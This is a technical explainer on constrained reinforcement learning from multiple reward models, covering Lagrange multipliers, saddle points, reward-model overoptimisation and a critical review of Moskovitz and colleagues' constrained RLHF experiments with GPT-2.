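# Constrained reinforcement learning from multiple reward models: Lagrange multipliers, saddle points and the case for learning the weights

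## What does it mean to train on several reward models under constraints?

Constrained reinforcement learning from multiple reward models trains a language model on several automatic scores at once, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity, without deciding beforehand exactly how much each score counts. The developer picks one score to maximise and sets a minimum or a maximum for each of the others. Training then adjusts the weights on the scores along with the model, raising the weight of a score that misses its minimum and lowering the weight of one that clears it comfortably. Mathematicians call these weights Lagrange multipliers and were using them long before language models existed.

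### Reward models and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded actions more probable. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy, written π, is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token.

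Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit one to human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that outputs a single score, so that the continuation people chose would tend to score highest. Then they trained GPT-2, the policy, to raise that score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On simple style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

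Most later work collects choices between two answers and assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

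Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and π_0 is the model before training. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty was meant partly to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful.

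Outside that range the scores can mislead badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. The small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With d the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(a − b log d), where a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

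When Gao and colleagues varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may be sensitive to their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that a flawed score remains flawed even close to the starting model. The penalty therefore limits the damage but does not correct the score. Some recent large-scale training for reasoning omits the penalty altogether.

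How far a policy can safely be optimized against a reward model depends only weakly on how much human judgement went into that model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theoretical model, checked against experiments, in which the attainable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

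Overoptimisation is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score equal to true quality plus a constant still ranks every answer correctly, even though every score is wrong, so selecting the best-scoring answers cannot lower quality on average. The harmful errors are those that favour outputs the optimiser can find.

### Adding rewards up with fixed weights

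A single score for overall quality doesn't show how a response does on each aspect of quality, so developers often train one reward model per aspect and add the weighted results: r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … This sum is called a composite reward. Developers usually choose the weights before training and keep them fixed. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a composite reward for long answers to factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness weighted at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, plus a KL penalty. People found fewer factual errors in the resulting answers than in those of a model trained on one overall preference score.

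The weights mattered a great deal. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the other two alone, answers became almost half as long again. The share of sentences that the accuracy model passed rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model passed fell from 64% to 43%. These rewards conflict because the relevance model penalises background material, which supplies much of the accurate and complete content. During training, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then rose.

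In other settings, changing the weights hardly changes the model's behaviour. One reason is that the rewards can have different scales. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. *SAW* (2026) uses the same pair, and its baseline adds them with equal weights, which gives correctness a range six times as wide as that of format. Rescaling would fix this, but Liu and colleagues also found a problem that rescaling does not solve. They trained a model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens, both 0 or 1. The length reward was easier to earn, and the model learned to earn it first. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share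 clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

Giving a dimension of quality extra weight can also fail to improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models that generate formal descriptions of workflows. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, every weighted reward led towards outputs with better "pragmatic" quality and worse syntax, whichever dimension carried the extra weight. The evidence is thin in places (one variant left only 38 valid outputs to compare), but it agrees with the mathematics result that it is hard to predict how a weight will affect behaviour without running the training.

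*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) stresses that training length adds a further complication. Each reward model stops tracking quality at a different score. A weighting that gives good results after some number of steps may push one component far past that score if training continues. Stopping early is a poor remedy because the right time to stop for one component is too early or too late for another. Once the scores are summed, the policy update also doesn't show which component caused a change.

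Fixed weights nevertheless remain common practice, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They are awkward to choose because a weight is an exchange rate, which means the developer has to decide, for example, how many points of relevance a point of accuracy is worth. People seldom know this, but they more often know what level of each would be acceptable.

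### Thresholds in place of weights

The formal version of "maximise this, keep those at acceptable levels" is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and one reward. For a language model the state is the text so far, and an action appends a token to it. A CMDP has several rewards r_0, r_1, …, r_N over the same states and actions. Write v_i(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average under r_i. When a reward model scores only finished answers, v_i(π) is (leaving aside any discount for later rewards) just the average score. The problem, in the form that Csaba Szepesvári sets out in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), is then:

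maximise v_0(π) subject to v_i(π) ≥ θ_i for i = 1, …, N

The reward r_0 is the task reward and the numbers θ_i are thresholds. A constraint that caps a quantity has the inequality reversed.

The designer can choose which scores to maximise, which to constrain and where to set the thresholds. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximise a helpfulness score while a separate "cost model" measures harm. Girgis and colleagues use costs that equal 1 when a run breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.01 allows at most 1% of runs to break it. Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds at the proxy points, the scores beyond which a higher reward no longer indicates higher quality.

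Setting thresholds also takes information. A reward model's raw score has an arbitrary zero, so a threshold of, say, 1.7 is meaningless until someone has looked at outputs that score 1.7. Using constraints also doesn't always remove the need to choose weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) places thresholds on only some of the rewards and combines the rest in a weighted sum, with weights that the user supplies.

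To solve a CMDP, the standard approach folds the constraints into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = v_0(π) + Σ λ_i (v_i(π) − θ_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

The bracket is positive when the policy more than satisfies a constraint and negative when the policy violates it. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers λ_i to decrease L. Textbooks describe this as a game between two players. Here, one player is an optimiser acting on a neural network and the other is a rule for updating the multipliers.

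The game recovers the original problem. If a policy meets every constraint, no bracket is negative, so setting every multiplier to zero minimises L, which then equals v_0(π). If a policy violates constraint i, raising λ_i lowers L without limit. A policy that maximises L against the worst possible multipliers must therefore have the highest v_0 among the policies that satisfy the constraints.

When the multipliers are fixed, the terms λ_i θ_i are constants, and increasing L amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on r_0 + Σ λ_i r_i, which is again a composite reward. Szepesvári describes the multipliers as "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. Unlike in the previous scheme, they change during training.

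The solution is a saddle point, a pair (π⋆, λ⋆) such that, for every policy π and every list of non-negative multipliers λ,

L(π, λ⋆) ≤ L(π⋆, λ⋆) ≤ L(π⋆, λ)

The left inequality means that no other policy gives a higher L with the multipliers fixed at λ⋆, and the right inequality means that no other multipliers give a lower L with the policy fixed at π⋆. The right inequality also implies that π⋆ meets every constraint, since otherwise increasing the multiplier on a violated constraint would lower L. Similarly, λ⋆_i must be zero wherever π⋆ more than satisfies constraint i, since otherwise decreasing λ⋆_i would lower L. The added terms are therefore all zero at a saddle point, and L(π⋆, λ⋆) = v_0(π⋆). Any other policy π that meets the constraints has v_0(π) ≤ L(π, λ⋆) ≤ v_0(π⋆), so π⋆ solves the constrained problem.

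For example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number x. The task reward is −x², which falls as x moves away from the starting model at x = 0, and the constrained score is x itself, which must be at least 0.5. Then L = −x² + λ(x − 0.5), and for a given λ the best choice is x = λ/2. At λ = 0.6 the best x is 0.3, which misses the threshold, so λ should rise. At λ = 1.4 it is 0.7, more than the constraint requires, so λ should fall. At λ = 1 it is 0.5, which meets the threshold exactly, so λ should stay there. This value of λ is the rate at which the task reward falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by a small amount δ would lower the task reward by about 1 × δ.

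### One round of joint training

Solving for the best policy at each λ is infeasible with a real language model, so joint training updates both the policy and the multipliers a little in every round. The version here follows Moskovitz and colleagues, who worked with a dialogue model. One of their rewards, the intent score, had a threshold of 0.48 and is the share of replies whose purpose (asking, informing and so on) matches that of the human reply in the data.

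The round begins when the current policy generates replies to a batch of prompts. Every reward model scores every reply, and the procedure keeps the scores separate.

The next step is to compute the advantage, which is how much better or worse a reply did than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for this kind of training) gets this expectation from an auxiliary network that predicts the reward still to come. Moskovitz and colleagues use one such network per reward, so each reward has its own advantage A_i. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method now common for language models, doesn't use a predictor. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

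The multipliers enter when the procedure mixes the advantages:

A = A_0 + Σ λ_i A_i

Suppose a reply has a task advantage of +0.5 and an intent advantage of −1.0, and the intent multiplier is 0.30. The mixed advantage is 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the update makes the reply more probable. If the multiplier is 0.54, the mixed advantage is −0.04 and the update makes the reply less probable.

Under GRPO, mixing rewards before dividing by the standard deviation gives different results from mixing them afterwards. Girgis and colleagues show that summing the raw rewards and then standardising the total gives each component an effective weight of λ_i s_i / s, where s_i is the spread of that component within the group and s is the spread of the total. Because s depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the other components. For example, if two uncorrelated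 signals each have a spread of 1 and a weight of 1, both have an effective weight of 0.71. Doubling the first weight lowers the second signal's effective weight to 0.45, even though its own multiplier hasn't changed. Standardising each reward separately before mixing removes this side effect and also corrects the mismatch in ranges that caused problems with the tool-calling rewards.

PPO then updates the policy. For each token, it divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the policy that generated the reply, and multiplies this ratio by the mixed advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a range around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the dialogue experiments), which limits how much one batch can change the policy.

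Last come the multipliers. The slope of L with respect to λ_i is v_i(π) − θ_i, and the aim is to lower L, so the rule is

λ_i ← max{0, λ_i + η (θ_i − v̂_i)}

where v̂_i is the measured score and η a step size. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the same rule for use with GRPO and starts all multipliers at zero. With a threshold of 0.48, a measured intent score of 0.40 and a step size of 0.5, the change is 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.04, and a multiplier of 0.30 rises to 0.34. If the score later reaches 0.52, the multiplier falls by 0.02. The maximum with zero keeps it from turning negative, which would amount to rewarding the policy for a low score.

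As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past shortfalls. A small but persistent violation can therefore add as much weight as a large, brief one. In the example, six rounds at a score of 0.40 would raise the multiplier from 0.30 to 0.54, the value at which the reply above went from encouraged to discouraged.

Dai and colleagues estimate the current level of harm from a moving average of the cost model's outputs, since a single batch is noisy. Implementations also differ in how far they train the policy between multiplier updates, from a few gradient steps to nearly full optimisation, and Li and colleagues sort the existing methods largely by this difference. Whether the small steps converge to a saddle point depends on what kind of convergence is meant.

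### The KL coefficient was already a multiplier

RLHF had a learned weight of this sort from early on. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance they wanted and let β vary:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

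β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

Moskovitz and colleagues used this kind of controller in their unconstrained baseline, with a target divergence of 0.5 and a starting β of 0.2. If the measured divergence is 0.6, it exceeds the target by a fifth, so e = 0.2 and β rises to 0.204. If the divergence is 0.45, it is a tenth below the target, so e = −0.1 and β falls by 1%.

Maximising v(π) subject to KL ≤ KL_target has the Lagrangian v(π) − β(KL − KL_target). The rule for its multiplier is to raise β when the divergence exceeds the target and lower it when the divergence is below, which is also what the controller does. But the controller multiplies β by a factor, while the textbook rule adds or subtracts an amount, so the controller's β never quite reaches zero. The clip also limits each change to 2%, so β needs at least about 35 updates to double, however large the violation is.

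A constant β, by contrast, is a fixed weight like any other, and the resulting distance is whatever training produces. Moskovitz and colleagues point out the equivalence in an appendix. Their main proposal is to treat the reward models themselves the way the KL term had been treated since 2019.

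## How did learned weights come to beat fixed ones in a dialogue model?

To test this proposal, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using about 35,000 training examples from DailyDialog, a dataset of dialogue transcripts. The work appeared in October 2023, when GPT-2 was already four years old and very small by current standards, and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The researchers set out to study overoptimisation in composite rewards, which they believed nobody had done before. They found that two methods that learned the weights during training ended with better results than the best fixed weighting they had found.

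### Two rewards and a substitute for human ratings

Both rewards compare the model's reply with the line that came next in the transcript. One is METEOR, a formula from machine translation that scores matches in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other is the intent score, in which a classifier gives each reply 1 if it has the same purpose as the human line and 0 otherwise. Both serve as reward models in training, although neither is a network fitted to people's preferences, as reward models usually are.

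Human ratings for every run would have cost too much, so six other text metrics took the place of the human judge. Three of them (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure overlap with the human line. The other three measure diversity, through counts of three-word sequences and the length of the longest reply. Moskovitz and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the range they had seen in runs trained on a single reward, and then computed

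evaluation score = ½ (mean of the overlap metrics + mean of the diversity metrics)

They chose the metrics so that pushing either reward far enough would lower this score, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences directly. Overoptimisation was therefore certain to appear, so the study can't show how often it occurs with real reward models.

The evaluation score also has little to do with whether a reply makes sense. In one sample conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that they need an examination, and the model has to answer as the patient. One of the trained models produced "What's wrong with your food?" as part of a reply that scored 0.67. The baseline's reply, "What's the matter? You're always so busy", scored 0.64. Neither is something a patient would say, and the difference in score means very little to a human reader.

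### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone to find where each reward stops tracking the evaluation score. They used five random seeds for each reward and no KL penalty. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell when plotted against the reward, and a plot against the KL divergence had the same shape.

This gives one proxy point per reward, but these points may not suit the two rewards combined. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so the METEOR value at which evaluation peaks depends on the intent score at that point.

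As a toy example, suppose true quality is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², where x and y are two reward scores that both start at 0, so the best policy has both at 1. If training on x alone also raises y at half the rate, then y = x/2, and quality peaks at x = 1.2, because slightly overshooting x lowers quality less than moving y closer to 1 raises it. If y instead fell at half the rate at which x rose, the peak would be at x = 0.4. The peak would be at x = 1 only if y stayed still. In the first case, training on y alone would by symmetry give a peak at y = 1.2, and a developer who used 1.2 for both thresholds would overshoot on both.

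Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by pooling the measurements from all ten runs and fitting a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. The surface peaks at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. This peak differs from the pair of separately measured proxy points, and using it to set thresholds gave better results.

The estimate is rough. The surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients, and its highest point is a prediction that no single run reached. The researchers masked regions with sparse data to avoid false peaks, using a procedure they call "purely heuristic". However, the surface kept its basic shape when they fitted it to 5 measurements per run instead of 20.

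A useful proxy point may not exist. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation against a flawed score intensifies along a single path, so it either rises and then falls or moves in one direction throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through an example of each with only five possible outputs. Under one flawed score, true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The other score's largest error is on an output that the starting model already produces often, and true reward declines from the beginning, so every threshold above the starting score does harm.

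The theorem also covers only a single path. With two rewards, a policy can take many paths, and the surface fitted to the GPT-2 runs had more than one peak.

### Five objectives

After setting the thresholds, a developer must choose the task reward and decide whether a score may exceed its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of making these choices. They write the multipliers as μ for inequality constraints and ξ for equality constraints.

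| Method | What it maximises | Condition on METEOR and intent | Weights on the two rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | weighted sum of the two rewards, with a target for the KL divergence | none | fixed |
| PPO-SAT | minus the weighted squared distance from the thresholds | equal to the threshold, pursued through the reward | fixed |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | at least the threshold | learned, never negative |
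| All-PPO | weighted sum of the two rewards | at most the threshold | fixed in the sum, learned in the constraints |
| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | equal to the threshold | learned, may turn negative |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual arrangement. In ordinary RLHF the rewards are the goal and the KL term is the restraint. Here the task reward is the negative KL divergence, which is highest when the policy doesn't move at all, so the policy changes only because the constraints force it to. The reasoning follows a comparison that Gao and colleagues had made: divergence is a resource that training spends, and a run should buy the required scores as cheaply as possible.

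The two methods differ once a score reaches its threshold. Under μ-PPO the multiplier falls, and the score can keep rising if training on the other reward pulls it up. Under ξ-PPO the multiplier can drop below zero, which penalizes the policy for scoring higher. The textbook rule prevents this by taking the maximum with zero, but the penalty is useful here because a score beyond its proxy point does harm. All-PPO both rewards and caps the same two scores.

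In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO the advantages combine as

A = (2 − w_1 − w_2) A_KL + w_1 A_METEOR + w_2 A_intent

where w_1 and w_2 are the multipliers after a function that keeps them from exceeding 1. The more weight the constraints take, the less remains for the KL term, and when both weights reach 1 it disappears.

PPO-SAT has the thresholds without the learned weights, but a poor result for it is weak evidence about whether thresholds with fixed weights could work. As written, its reward −Σ α_i (r_i − θ_i)² applies to single replies, while the constraints in the other methods apply to averages. An intent reward is either 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, a reply with the right intent loses (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 and a reply with the wrong intent loses 0.48² = 0.23, so the formula slightly favours the wrong intent and is maximised when the average intent score is 0.

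### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. PPO, PPO-SAT and All-PPO stayed below them. The curves, each an average over five seeds, lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70, so the whole contest takes place within about a tenth of the scale.

The two reward scores mostly met their constraints. ξ-PPO approximately hit both thresholds, and All-PPO stayed under them. μ-PPO reached both, but its intent score kept climbing past 0.48. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. They attribute All-PPO's weaker result to instability, since its multipliers and scores swung widely during training.

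They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, 384,000 steps instead of 128,000, with three seeds and without retuning. ξ-PPO held up better, as one would expect if its multipliers decreased once the scores reached their thresholds. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable at about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score dropped too.

The results depended a good deal on the thresholds. With both set 10% lower (0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent), the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy met the easier targets early and training could then shift weight to the KL term, but it levelled off at a lower value. With both set 10% higher (0.25 and 0.53), training kept optimizing the rewards past the point where they were useful and gave no weight to the KL term. This happened because, in the formula for combining advantages,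 a persistent shortfall drives both weights towards 1. At that limit, the method is a fixed, equal weighting of METEOR and intent with no KL penalty. The developer therefore no longer has to know the right weights, but still needs thresholds accurate to better than 10%.

### Searching for thresholds during a single run

Locating the proxy points took ten training runs before the real one could start. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find thresholds within a single run, using Nelder–Mead, a 1965 method for maximising a function without knowing its slope.

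With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form the corners of a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair in turn, and the procedure measures the evaluation score there. The search then tries to replace the worst corner with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst corner is at METEOR 0.15 and intent 0.40, and the midpoint is at 0.17 and 0.43, the new candidate is at 0.19 and 0.46. If the candidate beats every corner, the search tries a step twice as long in the same direction. If it scores badly, the search tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that also fails, it shrinks the triangle towards its best corner.

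The search builds its first triangle of target scores by making small random changes to the scores of the untrained GPT-2, because candidates drawn from the full range included pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair gets at most an eighth of the training steps, after which the procedure evaluates the policy whether or not it has reached the target. Without this limit, a run could spend most of its time on one impossible target.

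The search run took 256,000 steps and about 20 hours on one GPU. Tuning the PPO baseline took ten preliminary runs and a final one, for a total of 1.41 million steps and 88 to 110 hours. The search run outperformed the baseline with roughly a fifth of the steps and GPU time. The method also outperformed the baseline in a later experiment that added BLEU as a third reward, where the baseline had 15 tuning runs. However, BLEU is also one of the six evaluation metrics, so part of that evaluation measured something the training directly rewarded.

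Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the region of attainable threshold pairs is small, so there is a moderate chance that the first triangle already contains a decent pair. One of their searches stopped at a lower peak of the surface instead of the highest one. If human judges replaced the text metrics, each measurement would require pausing training to collect ratings.

### Did learning the weights cause the improvement?

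Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO performed strongly because of "the beneficial effects of jointly optimizing the policy and Lagrange multipliers". In support, they note that training with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values is not guaranteed to converge to a saddle point, citing Szepesvári's blog post and earlier experiments by Moskovitz and other co-authors.

No run in the study held the final multipliers fixed, so it is unclear whether the dialogue model benefited from finding good weights or from changing them during training. A test would take the multipliers from a finished ξ-PPO run and hold them constant from the first step of a new run, leaving everything else the same. If the new policy did as well as the original, the benefit would have come from finding good weights, and if it did worse, from changing them along the way.

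Comparing PPO and ξ-PPO alone can't show which of their differences mattered, because there are several. Unlike PPO, ξ-PPO has thresholds and trains a separate value predictor for each reward. It can also penalise a high score, which PPO can't do because its weights are positive. Nor are all of PPO's weights fixed, since the baseline uses an adaptive KL coefficient.

All-PPO is a problem for the conjecture too. It also learned multipliers together with the policy, from the same thresholds, but it did not make the same gains. So joint optimisation was not enough by itself, and the choice of objective must have mattered.

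Training can also use thresholds without learned weights. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) passes each reward through a fixed curve before adding the results. Scores below an acceptable level strongly affect the total, while improvements above that level add little. The method outperformed its baselines, so it is plausible that thresholds account for some of ξ-PPO's advantage. This evidence is indirect because the curve applies to each reply, whereas ξ-PPO's constraints apply to averages.

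### Was the comparison fair?

Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten tuning runs each, to match the ten runs used to find the proxy points. PPO's best setting weighted intent at 1.0 and METEOR at 0.5.

The ten PPO runs tested only seven distinct ratios between the two reward weights, from 1:3 to 4:1. Four of the runs weighted the rewards equally and differed only in the size of the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). With an adaptive KL coefficient, multiplying both rewards by the same factor should change little, provided the coefficient has time to adjust.

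A more serious problem is that the sweep varied the two reward weights but left the baseline's KL target at 0.5. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had no KL target and could move as far from the starting model as they needed to meet the thresholds. If the best evaluation scores occur at a KL divergence other than 0.5, the baseline could not have settled there with any choice of reward weights, and part of the gap between the methods would come from the untuned target.

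All the methods needed the evaluation score to choose their settings and were then ranked by that same score. The constrained methods also used more information from it, since a sweep of fixed weights yields one winner out of ten, while the surface used 20 measurements from each run. A baseline given the same measurements could have stopped training at the best moment, but the comparison includes no baseline with early stopping. These points make it believable that ξ-PPO found better policies on this task, but leave open how much a well-tuned fixed weighting would have closed the gap.

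### The method as a baseline on a larger model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented ξ-PPO to compare it with their own method. They used Alpaca-7B as the policy and reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The reward models were trained on preference labels from a larger gold model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, recorded the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious of these scores.

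Dai and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm. The original passes each multiplier through the tanh function, which levels off smoothly towards −1 and 1, but they clipped the multiplier at those limits instead. Their large batches allowed relatively few updates, and with tanh the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint.

The constraint held the reward model's score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. This problem is more basic than a badly chosen threshold, because many different policies can have the same average reward without being equally good.

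Another measurement in the same paper suggests how this could happen. Dai and colleagues sorted replies by whether they contained tokens that were very improbable given the reward model's training data. In one run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the replies contained no such tokens, and on 58% when they did. Replies with such tokens became more common as ordinary training went on. Two policies with the same average score could therefore differ in how many of their replies the reward model scores reliably.

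The constrained method also had the least stable reply lengths of the methods they tested, which they attributed to the general instability of Lagrangian training. Their own method, which assigns the lowest possible value to those improbable tokens, achieved the highest gold scores. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than its inventors do, so the ranking deserves some caution. But the finding that the gold score drifted while the reward stayed nearly constant doesn't depend on the ranking.

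The Alpaca experiments, however, used only one reward. They test whether a threshold on a learned reward model prevents overoptimisation, so they neither support nor weaken the claim about weighting several rewards. *SAW* does adapt the weights on several rewards, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but it sets them according to how much each reward varies within a batch and has no thresholds. Its equal-weight baseline is also easier to beat than the tuned weighting that ξ-PPO was compared with.

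## Why not find the right weights and then fix them?

If some set of multipliers solves the constrained problem, a developer could find those multipliers once, then train the final model on an ordinary composite reward with them as fixed weights. But "Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" notes that such training may never reach a saddle point. A problem with one prompt and two responses shows why.

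### One prompt and two responses

Response A earns a task reward r_0 of 1 and a constrained reward r_1 of 0, while response B earns (r_0, r_1) = (0, 1). A could be a detailed answer and B a brief one, with r_1 rewarding brevity. The average of r_1 must be at least 0.6, so at least 60% of replies have to be brief.

If the policy picks A with probability p, the average task reward is p and the average of r_1 is 1 − p. Any p up to 0.4 meets the constraint, and the best choice is p = 0.4. The Lagrangian is

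L(p, λ) = p + λ(1 − p − 0.6) = 0.4λ + (1 − λ)p

When λ is below 1, L is highest at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.6λ. When λ is above 1, L is highest at p = 0, where it equals 0.4λ. This highest value therefore falls until λ reaches 1 and rises after that. The optimal multiplier makes it as low as possible, so the optimal multiplier is 1.

Suppose the developer knows this and trains a fresh model on r_0 + 1 × r_1. Both responses score 1, so every policy has the same average score and the reward doesn't favour p = 0.4 over 0.1 or 0.9. The advantages are all zero, so training doesn't change the policy. A model that starts out choosing A half the time will keep doing so, and its average r_1 will stay at 0.5, below the threshold.

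Adjusting the weight doesn't help. At 0.99, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99, so the trained policy always picks A and no reply is brief. At 1.01, it always picks B, which exceeds the threshold by 0.4 and earns no task reward. The small gap hardly matters under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a gap of 0.01 produce as large an update as a gap of 1. A run at 1.01 that starts from p = 0.5 passes through p = 0.4 on its way to 0. A developer watching the scores could stop it there, but then the policy would depend on the stopping rule rather than the weight.

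At a saddle point, no change of policy raises L and no change of multiplier lowers it. Training with a frozen multiplier enforces only the first condition. Since L = p + λ(0.4 − p), L equals 0.4 for every p when λ = 1, so p = 0.9 meets the first condition as well as p = 0.4 does. Only p = 0.4 also meets the second, because raising λ lowers L whenever p is above 0.4, and reducing λ lowers L whenever p is below 0.4.

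### Why the best policy can be random

The same thing can happen in much larger problems, and the standard way to see this is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for every state s and action a, the share of time that the policy spends taking a in s:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a)

Here S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In the two-response problem, the occupancy measure is the pair (p, 1 − p).

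The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares:

(1 − γ) v_i(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r_i(s, a)

Values are therefore linear in the occupancy measure. For example, an equal mixture of two occupancy measures has a value midway between their two values, under every reward. Values are generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an action taken now changes which states come later.

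Not every list of shares is possible, because the share of time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the policy arrives there, either at the start or from other states. These conditions are linear equations, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, as *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) notes for long-run averages.

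A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner. In an ordinary decision problem, with one reward and no constraints, the corners are deterministic policies, so there is always a deterministic optimum. A threshold cuts the polytope and creates new corners that mix some of the old ones. If the best remaining policy is one of these new corners, it has to be random. In the two-response problem, the polytope is a line from "always A" to "always B", and the threshold cuts it at p = 0.4.

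With the multipliers fixed at their optimal values, the composite reward is an ordinary reward, so some deterministic policy maximises it. If every solution of the constrained problem is random, this deterministic policy is not a solution. But by the definition of a saddle point, the saddle-point policy also maximises the composite reward. The composite reward therefore has at least two maximisers, and since values are linear, every mixture of the two is also a maximiser. An algorithm that maximises the composite reward may return any of these policies.

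In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the plan of solving for the policy with the optimal multipliers "seriously flawed" for this reason. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023), a study of constrained control tasks, named the mistake the "scalarization fallacy".

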